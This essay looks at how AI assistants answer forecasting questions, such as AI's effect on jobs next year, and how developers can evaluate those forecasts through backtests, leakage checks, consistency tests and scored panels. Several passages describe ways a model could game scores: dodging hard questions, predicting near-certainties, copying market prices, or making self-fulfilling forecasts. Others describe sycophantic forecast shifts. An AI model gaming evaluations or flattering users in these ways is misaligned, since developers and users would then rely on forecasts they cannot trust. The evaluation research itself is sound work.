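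A wide range is still informative. If a share's price typically moves by 40% a year, and the forecast is centred on no change, an 80% range for next December runs from a loss of about 40% to a gain of about 67% (e^(±1.28 × 0.4), on the usual assumption of a bell curve for proportional changes). A base rate also helps, such as Bessembinder's (2018) finding that four in seven US common stocks since 1926 had earned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills. The assistant could reply, "I can't tell you whether it will beat the market. A share like this could lose 40% in a year, so I'd start with whether you could afford that." This reply doesn't tell the person whether to buy or sell, but it probably covers what they most need to know.

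Elections are easier to forecast than shares, because polls contain useful information and prediction markets give odds on most big races. Developers have still been wary of them: in 2024, Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer, and OpenAI had ChatGPT direct people who asked for results to the Associated Press and Reuters. Developers revise such rules from one election to the next, and no published test seems to compare how today's assistants answer "Who will win?" The October 2025 Spec gives little support to a blanket refusal. Predicting who will win is different from saying who should, and under one of the Spec's guidelines, no topic is off limits merely because it is controversial.

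The main danger is that readers misunderstand the number. If a candidate's expected share of a two-party vote is 52%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of winning is 84%. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that people who saw a probability of winning were more certain of the outcome than people who saw a vote share, and that some confused the two. In a game that imitated voting, lopsided probabilities also made people less likely to pay to vote. An assistant should therefore give both figures: "She's slightly ahead, at about 52% of the vote. I'd give her an 84% chance of winning, so she'd still lose about one time in six." Once the polls close, it should look up the count instead of predicting the result.

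The third case combines all the difficulties. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. "Forgive" might mean staying together or only no longer being angry. The assistant has heard just the user's side, in one sentence. A careless answer could hurt both the user and the girlfriend, who isn't in the conversation.

OpenAI's approved reply expresses sympathy, calls forgiveness deeply personal and declines to predict her response, then offers to talk about rebuilding trust. The reply it rejects is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry", which the Spec treats as a white lie. OpenAI is clearly right to reject that, but its stated reason for declining, that forgiveness is personal, would rule out too many predictions. Divorce is personal too, and Alexander's imagined AI put a couple's chance of it at 85% after reading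 their messages. The assistant in OpenAI's example lacks evidence, and it could say, "I can't tell from this. Some people forgive an affair and others never do. Has she said anything about what she wants?" A percentage would add little here, and a low one might persuade the user not to apologise.

### When the user hopes for a particular answer

The wording of "My job's safe next year, right?" invites a yes. Under the October 2025 Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases an objective question, although the assistant can acknowledge the user's view and ask about the reasons for it. OpenAI kept this aim when it rewrote the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) says the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

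The assistant has to separate a user's hope from any evidence that comes with it. "I'm sure I'll be fine" should not change the forecast, but "I'll be fine, they've just renewed my contract until 2028" should make it more favorable. The same applies when someone wants to hear bad news ("AI will wipe out office jobs next year, won't it?"). A developer can test this by asking the same question with opposite hopes attached and checking that the forecast stays the same. The tone can reasonably differ, since a frightened person may want the most useful next step before the probability, while a union researcher may want neither comfort nor advice.

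Sometimes a request for something else depends on a forecast, such as "Help me write to my college. I'm dropping the course because AI will have taken all the jobs by next year." In a similar example in the Spec, a user who has previously told the assistant about saving for a home wants a resignation letter for the next day. OpenAI wants the assistant to raise the conflict before it writes the letter. With the student, the assistant should briefly question the belief about jobs and then respect the student's decision. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Spec that sets the same limit, under which the model can help people reflect but shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

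### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his main example, depositors hear that a sound bank will fail, withdraw their money and so make it fail. A self-defeating forecast prevents what it predicts, as when a warning about a shortage leads people to stock up in time. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem mathematically. It calls a prediction performatively stable if it is still the best one for the world after people have reacted to it. A prediction is performatively optimal if no other would score better once people's reactions to each are counted. The stable and optimal predictions can differ.

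Suppose a call-centre company has an 80% chance of cutting staff in 2027 if nobody publishes a forecast. The higher the published probability q, the harder the union campaigns against the cuts, so their chance becomes 0.8 − 0.5q. If an assistant used by the whole workforce announces 80%, the chance falls to 40%. If it corrects its forecast to 40%, the union campaigns less and the chance rises to 60%. Further corrections give 50%, 55% and 52.5%, and they settle at about 53%, the stable forecast, where q = 0.8 − 0.5q. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated correction converges if outcomes react weakly enough to the prediction and the scoring meets some conditions.

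Self-fulfilling forecasts are more troubling. Suppose customers leave a company when they hear it may close, so that if a forecaster announces a probability q of closure, the actual probability is 0.1 + 0.8q. The stable forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster announces 0%, the company has a 10% chance of closing and the expected score improves to 0.10. Announcing 100% raises the chance of closure to 90% and also gives an expected score of 0.10. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore announce 0% or 100%, and announcing 100% helps to ruin the company. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event's probability. When it does, a proper scoring rule can reward forecasters for influencing the outcome.

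A single reply will not change US employment, but an assistant gives much the same answer to millions of people, some of whom are choosing careers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. If students and hospitals had followed his advice, the forecast would still have been wrong, and patients would have been harmed by a shortage of radiologists.

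Harford is uneasy about this kind of influence because predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and some of the world's most powerful companies control the AI systems. He cites Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy* and argues that the surest way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them go there. This concern matters most when people can easily act on the forecast, as customers of a bank or a small company can, and much less for a forecast of next year's inflation rate in a country whose people aren't reading the answer.

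Harford also thinks that much of a forecast's value lies in the work of making it. Someone who is just given a probability misses that work, much as someone who has an AI write an essay misses the thinking involved in drafting. Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. This is a good reason for the careers adviser to work through the question with pupils, but a weaker reason to withhold a number from a business owner whose budget is due on Friday. An assistant can serve both by giving its main reasons and offering to start from the user's own estimate. That would fit OpenAI's newer aim of "facilitating human agency", which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

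When a reaction is likely, the assistant should state what reaction it has assumed. It could tell the workers, "If the union does nothing, I'd put the chance of cuts at 80%. I expect a campaign, so my forecast is nearer 55%." This warns them truthfully and shows that they can change the outcome. For the depositor, information about deposit insurance may be more useful than a forecast. US federal insurance covers at least $250,000 per depositor at an insured bank, so most people would keep their money even if the bank failed, and knowing that gives them no reason to join a run.

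### Three replies to the question about jobs

The question "How will AI change jobs next year?" is vague but mostly harmless, and its answer is only moderately unpredictable, so the assistant should state an assumption and answer. In the examples below, the survey results and the current unemployment rate are real, and the forecasts are illustrations. All three examples give percentages the user didn't request, contrary to the October 2025 rule.

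The short reply is for someone who has given no clue about why they are asking:

> I'm assuming you mean the US. Most employers there report that AI hasn't changed how many people they employ. I expect slower hiring in some office jobs next year, but not mass layoffs. I think there's about an 80% chance that the official unemployment rate for November 2027 will be below 5% (it's 4.0% now). What kind of work did you have in mind?

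The first sentence after the assumption states a trend, and the next commits the assistant to a forecast. The probability is given with a source, month and threshold, so it needs no separate criterion. The threshold is 5% because the forecast is meant to test the claim that there won't be mass layoffs. An unemployment rate below 5% would mean at most about 1.7 million more unemployed people, but a higher rate could have causes other than AI. The question comes last so that people who already have what they wanted can ignore it.

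A medium reply suits the call-centre owner, who has mentioned the business and the budget:

> I'll assume you mean US call centres during 2027. AI already handles many simple customer queries, but its effect on employment across the economy has been small. In a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, nine in ten reported no effect at their firms over the past three years. I expect call-centre employment to fall by about 3% next year, mainly because employers won't replace everyone who leaves, with an 80% chance of a change between a 7% fall and a 1% rise. I'd check this against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for December 2026 and December 2027. A single company can differ a lot from the industry. If you tell me your staff turnover and whether you plan to buy an AI agent, I can help you work out a range for your own payroll.

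The owner needs a quantity to plan with, so the assistant gives a range instead of a single probability. It skips the national unemployment rate, which wouldn't change the budget. It names the official figures, although they cover companies whose main business is running call centres and leave out the customer-service departments of banks and shops. The assistant is right to ask about turnover because a company that loses a third of its staff each year can shrink without layoffs.

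The union researcher has asked for a full answer, including unlikely possibilities:

> I've assumed you mean the US in 2027, and the probabilities are my own estimates. "Change" could refer to the number of jobs, which jobs they are, or the work itself. In a 2026 survey of executives in four countries, nine in ten reported no effect from AI over the previous three years, and the average forecast was that it would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. I expect a cut of about 0.2% in 2027, too small to see in national figures. There's an 80% chance that the official unemployment rate for November 2027 is below 5%, compared with 4.0% now, though a higher rate could have other causes, such as a recession. As for which jobs change, I expect call-centre employment to fall by about 3%, with an 80% chance of something between a 7% fall and a 1% rise. There's a 10% chance of a larger fall, which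 is the case I'd prepare for. This forecast can be checked against the official figures for December 2027. As for the work itself, about 20% of US firms reported using AI in early May 2026, up from 18% around the turn of the year, and I'd give a 60% chance that the Census Bureau's survey shows more than 25% in November 2027. All of this assumes that companies keep adopting AI at roughly the current pace. If they speed up, several of these forecasts will probably be wrong together. If unions win limits on AI agents in customer service, I'd expect a smaller fall in call-centre jobs.

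This reply answers several interpretations of the request because the researcher wants to avoid surprises and will accept a longer answer. It states the 10% tail separately because a reader could miss it within the range. The forecast for firms' AI use allows for a slowdown, since the share could pass 25% even if it grew more slowly than in early 2026. The last paragraph connects forecasts that might seem independent. It also mentions the union's own influence because the person asking may be able to use it.

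## Testing answers before the outcomes are known

Suppose a developer has to decide in December 2026 which of two versions of an assistant to release. Both answer the question about jobs with forecasts for 2027, so the decision comes long before the outcomes are known. Several tests give results sooner, but none directly measures accuracy a year ahead.

### Backtests and leakage

A backtest asks a model to forecast events whose outcomes the testers already know. The developer could tell both versions that it is December 2024, ask them about 2025 and have Brier scores the same day. The scores mean little if information from after the forecast date reaches the model, a problem known as leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage occurs through the questions, the search tool and the training data.

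The fact that a question can already be graded may reveal its answer. If someone from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and can already grade your reply, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100 was a sensible question in 2021, but in a 2025 backtest a model could rule out a yes from the test date alone, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* had resolved early in this way. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the test date.

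Questions written afterwards from news articles have a different bias, because news covers what happened. One such question, from a set by Dai, Teehan and Ren, is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the answer is probably yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model to spot such clues, without giving it any news. It was about 80% accurate on questions from this set, compared with 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site. If a backtest about jobs used questions written from news, it would similarly contain many layoffs and few companies that kept their staff.

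Search tools leak information about later events even when testers restrict results by date. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using what people care about now. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date only became politically famous in 2021. Another search, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page mentioning a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. A fixed archive of reliably dated articles avoids the wrong dates, but testers also need a ranking method that doesn't depend on later knowledge.

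Knowledge cutoffs are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When the testers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. A model's release date is a safer boundary, provided the developer doesn't later add news to the model's instructions.

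Clean backtests also can't cover a full year for a newly released model. A model released in September 2026 has only about three months of safe test questions by December, and the developer will probably have replaced it by the time it has a full year of them. A clean year-ahead backtest is already possible for an older model, but it measures only that model's accuracy.

### Betting on one scenario

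Even without leakage, a backtest can favour the wrong version because many outcomes in the same year share a cause. In a simplified example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss sets the chance of every event in the test at either two-thirds or one-third. For questions about jobs, the coin might stand for whether companies keep buying AI systems. The table gives the expected logarithmic score per question, where lower is better.

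| Forecast on every question | If events are likely | If events are unlikely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

A forecaster who can't see how a coin landed should say 50%, which gives the best average score. But in a long test, one of the forecasters who gave a bolder answer will almost certainly come first. A developer who tries twenty versions of a model on one period and releases the top scorer may be choosing the one that guessed luckily. It is unclear whether current models make bold guesses deliberately, but versions with different biases would produce the same effect by accident. Testing on several periods helps as long as the forecast dates differ too, because otherwise one election or recession can still decide every result.

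### Measuring and hiding leakage

Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. This can happen without leakage because a model's training data is more informative about events close to its cutoff than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie proved that testers can't separate this effect from leakage using scores alone, however many questions they include.

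Comparison with another model can separate the effect of leaked outcomes from that of stale knowledge. Suppose a version's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. On the same questions, a similar model that couldn't have seen any of the outcomes scores 0.17 and 0.19. Stale knowledge then explains 0.02 of the first model's difference and leakage the other 0.03, so its adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.18. This works only if stale knowledge affects both models equally. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leak in one model when they compared it with a better-matched model, but an apparent leak of 0.055 when they compared it with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

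Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. An honest forecast of 40% for an event that happened has a Brier penalty of 0.36. If a memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 70% and the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.09. To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of the test questions. One such document per question improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063.

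The only clear sign of leakage found among current models was a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff. The tests that found nothing could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.11, which is a serious limit for a developer comparing two versions that differ by 0.01.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leaks in the reasoning instead. They split each explanation into claims, checked when each claim became public, and weighted each one by how much it affected the forecast. On 827 questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, models without search had almost no leakage. With date-filtered search, 16.7 to 18.5% of the weighted reasoning used information that became public after the forecast date. A system that checked every claim and discarded the late ones reduced this to between 2.7 and 4.2%. The measure only detects information that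 appears in the explanation, so it would miss the leak if a model remembered an outcome and gave other reasons for its forecast.

Another approach is to test models on past events that have been disguised. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses five real events, including the dispute over banning TikTok in the US and the escalation of US tariffs. The researchers replaced every name and moved all the dates in each story by the same number of days, up to 180 earlier or later. Three other models then tried to identify the event, and the researchers revised or rejected any story whose event was recognizable. The models under test read the story up to a certain day and forecast the rest.

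Restoring the real names and dates raised the average score for probabilities by only 1 point out of 100. Remembering the real events may therefore have helped the models little, but the score would also have barely changed if they had recognised the stories through the disguise. The main score uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration, but the models' ranking stayed the same under the Brier and logarithmic scores. Disguise suits a self-contained story better than a question about jobs, because a forecaster needs to know that the country is the US and the year is 2027, and an invented country has no labour statistics to look up.

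### Consistency checks

Forecasts about related events must be consistent with each other, and a developer can check this without knowing any outcomes. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. An event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year, because anything that happens by June has also happened by December. Unlike backtests, these checks already work on forecasts for 2027.

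Suppose an assistant tells one user that US unemployment has a 30% chance of reaching 5% by June 2027, and tells another that it has a 22% chance of doing so by December 2027. Imagine that the assistant had to trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, at prices matching these probabilities. A bettor could sell the assistant the June contract for 30 cents, buy the December contract from it for 22 cents, and start 8 cents ahead.

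| When unemployment first reaches 5% | Bettor pays on June contract | Bettor receives on December contract | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June | $1 | $1 | $0.08 |
| July to December | $0 | $1 | $1.08 |
| Not in 2027 | $0 | $0 | $0.08 |

A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists against a set of forecasts exactly when no single probability distribution could produce them all. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the size of the guaranteed profit to evaluate language models.

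Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tried this with 15 models and 14 overlapping questions about a share's return the next day. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91. Each model answered the questions in separate conversations. When the most coherent model received all 14 at once, its inconsistencies almost disappeared. A developer should ask each question in a separate conversation, because different users' questions also arrive separately.

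In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. For 14 of them, the two chances added up to an average of between 104% and 117%. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as optimism, but their formula, success − (100 − failure), equals the total minus 100. A model that gives success 70% and failure 45% therefore scores +15, the same as one that gives success 45% and failure 70%. The result shows that most of the models' totals were too high, not that the models favoured good news. The excess vanished when the question stated a base rate, which is another reason for an assistant to look one up.

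*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such checks predict accuracy by comparing models' inconsistency with their later Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means that the less consistent models were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
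| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simple checks most people would think of first were among the less reliable predictors. The combined result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so a developer can't use the combined result to tell whether the more consistent of two similar versions is the better forecaster. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier.

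A model can also easily pass consistency checks without forecasting well. For example, one that always answers 50% passes the check on opposites. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found something similar with GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. When a language model not trained for this task reconciled related forecasts, it removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast removed most of the violations and improved the score by 9%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was under 3%. A developer should treat a glaring inconsistency as a bug, but shouldn't choose one version of a model over another just because it has fewer inconsistencies.

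### Hopes and fears in the question

To test whether a user's hopes change the forecast, a developer can write three versions of each of 200 forecast questions: one neutral, one in which the user hopes the event will happen and one in which the user dreads it. The developer gives each version to the assistant 20 times, in separate conversations. The score is the average probability the assistant gives in the hopeful versions minus the average in the fearful ones. A positive score means that the assistant shifts its forecasts toward what users want to hear.

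The repeats matter because a model's answers vary even when the question is the same. If single replies to a question have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 20 replies has a standard deviation of 8/√20 = 1.8 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A gap of 2 points on one question could easily be noise. Across 200 questions, the standard deviation of the average gap falls to about 0.2 points, so an average gap of 2 points would be a clear failure.

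Opinions are harder to test than hopes, since a user who says "I think they'll cut staff" may know something relevant. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore added a version in which an unnamed third party holds the same opinion. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of cuts at 40% when no opinion is given, 46% when somebody else expects cuts and 55% when the user does. The first 6 points might be a reasonable response to evidence. The other 9 suggest flattery, because they appear only when the opinion is the user's. Atwell and colleagues found such extra shifts in several models, on tasks that included forecasting how a conversation would end. But users may know more than a stranger about their own workplace, so some of the 9 points could be justified.

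Other measurements show that irrelevant wording can distort forecasts, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions about shares. "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" was among the notes that made forecasts most inconsistent, and even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect. *CheatBench* (2026) uses 100 replies per prompt to measure how far a model's average forecast moves towards the outcome that the user has money on or expects. Models had already moved in both directions on its seven forecast questions, so the questions are useful for comparing two versions but not for estimating how common the problem is.

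In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave different advice depending on whether the prompt described the same odds as a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The effect was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. Developers should therefore test the advice a model gives after a forecast, as well as the forecast probability.

A forecast should still change when the user supplies relevant facts. Cho and Koshiyama found that adding one favourable sentence instead of an unfavourable one, such as a founder's ten years of experience instead of none, raised two models' estimates by 20 to 26 points. Some change was justified. The developer also needs a few questions that vary the facts, because a model that ignored everything users wrote would get a perfect score on questions that vary only the user's hopes and fears.

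### Market prices and expert medians

A market price or the median of an expert survey can stand in for the outcome. Suppose the market price implies a 30% chance of unemployment above 5%, and the two versions give 35% and 50%. Their squared differences from the market's probability are 0.0025 and 0.04. If 30% is the true probability, these are exactly the amounts by which each version's expected Brier score is worse than that of a forecaster who answers 30%. The comparison takes seconds and works for events a year away.

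Comparing answers with the crowd's forecasts also assumes that the crowd is right. A version of the assistant that gave AI a 25% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 would have looked worse than one that repeated the forecasters' 5%, though 25% was closer to what happened. Experts may all be wrong in the same way about AI's effects, so rewarding answers for matching theirs could be a mistake on those questions.

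A model could get a perfect score on a test of closeness to the market by copying the price, which is already a problem on ForecastBench's market questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues note that people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model could find those odds through search or in its training data. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models shown market data mostly stayed close to the market, usually with somewhat less extreme probabilities. That would count as skill on this test, and a developer who trained on it would be teaching the model to look up prices.

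Blocking prediction sites during the test helps, though news articles often quote the odds. Paleka and colleagues would rather test whether the model can beat the market price, as Dominus did, but that requires knowing the outcomes. Until then, large disagreements with the market are the most useful part of the comparison. If one version is more than 20 points from the market on a question, somebody should read its reasoning, which may contain a mistake about the deadline or a point that traders missed.

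Questions about jobs seldom have a prediction market, so a developer can compare the assistant's answers with expert medians, such as those on Metaculus' labour hub. The developer should give the assistant only information from before the experts answered. Otherwise, a version that reacts correctly to newer figures will seem wrong.

### Grading the form of an answer

The developer can also grade how an answer is put together, with a rubric such as this one:

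| Item | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Trend and forecast | The reader can tell what is already happening from what the assistant expects |
| Likelihood | Each main forecast has a probability, or a range with one |
| Deadline | The forecast names a month or a year |
| Right year | An answer given in December 2026 treats 2027 as next year |
| Settlement | The answer names a figure or event that would show whether the forecast was right |

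A person or another language model can grade the answers. Ordinary software should check the year, since a second model may make the same mistake about the date as the first. The developer should also repeat the request with different dates, including one in early January, to catch a version that has only learned to write "2027".

A rubric tests things that users need, and it gives a result the same afternoon. It says nothing about accuracy, because it checks whether a probability is there and not whether it is any good. Consider this answer:

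> About 20% of US firms reported using AI in early May 2026. I think there's a 90% chance that the official US unemployment rate for November 2027 will be 15% or higher.

It gets every point but is absurd, since unemployment is 4.0% and would have to almost quadruple in a year. Changing 90% to 1% would make it a sensible forecast without changing the grade. If unemployment stays below 15%, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for the 90% forecast and 0.0001 for the 1% forecast. The answer "Hiring will probably slow in some offices, but I don't expect mass layoffs" may well be right, but it loses most of the points.

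Training on the rubric would make this worse, because a model can learn to attach a percentage and a date to any guess. The rubric works better as a minimum standard for both versions, since an answer that passes it at least contains a forecast that somebody can score later.

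## Scoring answers after the outcomes are known

In early 2028, a developer will be able to check what an assistant predicted for 2027. To do this, the developer has to start saving the assistant's answers in December 2026.

### Setting up a panel

A developer could run the evaluation in six steps:

1. Fix the questions. The developer writes, say, 200 questions about 2027, each with private resolution criteria, and doesn't change them after seeing any answers.
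2. Ask as a user would. The criteria may specify the unemployment rate for November 2027, but the assistant receives "Is unemployment going to go up next year?" Each question goes to the released product, with its usual instructions and search tool, in a new conversation.
3. Store the full answer, the date, the exact model version and the pages that the search tool returned.
4. Extract each forecast and its probability, preferably the same day.
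5. Resolve the questions after their deadlines. The resolver should not see the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues kept the two apart so that a resolver's mistakes could not depend on what the model had predicted.
6. Score the forecasts, for example with the Brier score.

The panel should also include the question "How will AI change jobs next year?", but it needs extra preparation. The developer can list in advance the outcomes a good answer might cover, such as overall unemployment, call-centre jobs and graduate hiring, and then check which of them the assistant forecasts.

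Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, ran a small version of such a test. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, without a search tool, to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. They stored the answers and later compared them with the official figures. For the current month, the model's mean squared error was 0.080, about seven times that of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's published estimates (0.011). The model got the direction of change wrong in 7 of 13 months, compared with 2 for the Cleveland Fed. Its forecasts for later months hardly changed in response to new inflation figures.

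The researchers also backtested the same model on January 2019 to April 2023, and its error was only 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's. A developer relying on the backtest would have badly overestimated the model's accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, so the comparison between the two tests matters more than the size of its errors.

### Real conversations

A developer could instead sample real user conversations. These are more representative because they include follow-up questions, half-explained circumstances and odd phrasings that a panel's writer wouldn't think of. But they also contain private information, and what a forecast means may depend on something the user wrote ten messages earlier. Often only the user can say what happened. If the developer asks a year later whether people kept their jobs, those who lost them may be less likely to reply.

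Comparing versions of the assistant is also harder with users' questions than with the panel, which is the same for every version. One version may seem more accurate only because its users asked easier questions.

Real conversations are probably most useful for designing the panel. With users' permission, the developer can find out which predictions people ask for and how they word the requests. If 30% of the requests concern personal finance, questions on that subject should make up 30% of the score, even if they are only 10% of the panel.

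### From prose to probabilities

Suppose the assistant gives this answer to the question about jobs:

> AI will keep transforming customer service in 2027. Call-centre employment will probably fall, and companies may hire fewer graduates. I think the chance of a recession is about 30%.

| Claim | Probability | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep transforming customer service | None | Unfalsifiable, so record it as a claim without a forecast |
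| Call-centre employment will probably fall | About 70%, from the word "probably" | Score it |
| Companies may hire fewer graduates | None | "May" fits almost any probability, so record the forecast as missing |
| There will be a recession | 30% | Score it |

When an answer says "probably", the most useful probability to score is the one readers take from the word, because they will act on it. The developer can show the answer to twenty people, ask each what probability it gives, and use the median. Asking the model what probability it meant would measure something else, because the user never saw that number.

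The exact conversion often makes little difference to the score. If 75 of 100 events described as "probable" happen, reading the word as 70% or 80% gives a Brier score of 0.19, and reading it as 60% or 90% gives 0.21. The developer should try several conversions. If two versions swap ranks when the conversion changes, the test hasn't shown which is better.

Extraction should happen before anyone knows the outcomes. In the experiment by Belém and colleagues, how models interpreted another person's "likely" depended on whether the statement was true. If a model reads the answer in 2028 and has information that call-centre employment fell, it might therefore assign too high a number to "probably".

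Nobody seems to have measured how reliably language models extract forecasts from ordinary chat answers. Published tests mostly avoid the problem by prescribing a format. Alam and colleagues asked for one number per month, and a prompt in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* requires a probability for every listed outcome and a three-sentence rationale. A developer who wants to use a model for this should first have two people independently mark the forecasts in the same hundred answers, then check whether the model's extractions differ from theirs more than theirs differ from each other.

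Some claims will turn out partly true, and the success rate then depends on how they are counted. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Its ten predictions from 2025 include two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the rate for that year is 20% or 45%. The developer can avoid most of this ambiguity by writing down a threshold for each claim when it is extracted.

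### Making vagueness cost something

An assistant can improve its average score by forecasting only the easy questions. Suppose a panel has 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones. Version A forecasts them all, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.05 on the easy questions and 0.20 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.14. Version B scores 0.06 on the easy questions and answers the hard ones with "it could go either way, depending on many factors". Because those answers can't be scored, Version B's average is 0.06, which is better than Version A's even though Version A did better on the easy questions.

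| Version | Coverage | Brier score on its own forecasts | Brier score with 50% for each missing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B | 40% | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Coverage is the share of panel questions for which the answer contains a scorable forecast. Without it, version B looks more than twice as good, although it does worse on the easy questions and gives no scorable forecast on the rest. Counting each missing forecast as 50% corrects the ranking but penalizes the omission too heavily when an event is rare, since a reader who gets no forecast can still assume the event is unlikely. A base rate recorded in advance is a fairer substitute. If the assistant ought to decline a question, the developer should leave that question out of the coverage figure.

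When a request is open-ended, the assistant can also raise its score by choosing to predict things that are nearly certain. "There's a 99% chance that US unemployment will stay below 15%" will almost certainly get an excellent Brier score. To prevent this, the developer can compare each forecast with a simple baseline, such as the base rate or a forecast of no change, and give credit only for the improvement. The baseline for the unemployment forecast would also be near 99%, so the assistant would get almost no credit for it. Claims that were already true when the assistant made them should get no credit. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* describes a system that discards such claims before scoring.

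### Language models as resolvers

Resolving a question is usually easier than forecasting it, because the resolver only has to find an outcome that already exists. Models do this well, but not well enough to work unsupervised. The automatic checker in the paper on log probabilities matched a manual check on all 150 forecasts, but larger tests have found more mistakes. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), GPT-4o settled 89.3% of Polymarket questions correctly, compared with 98.2% for answers that people submitted to the market's settlement system. Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. In one study, models got 99.7% of questions about sports results right.

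Bosse and colleagues had three Gemini 3 Pro agents resolve each of their 1,499 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided when the three disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the results and found two wrong outcomes and two other questions that should have been annulled. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source, and on their own they would not have annulled any questions.

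Even a few incorrectly recorded outcomes can distort the scores of confident forecasts. Suppose events forecast at 98% happen 98% of the time, but the resolver records 2% of the outcomes incorrectly, at random. The expected Brier score nearly doubles, from 0.020 to 0.038, and a perfectly calibrated assistant looks overconfident.

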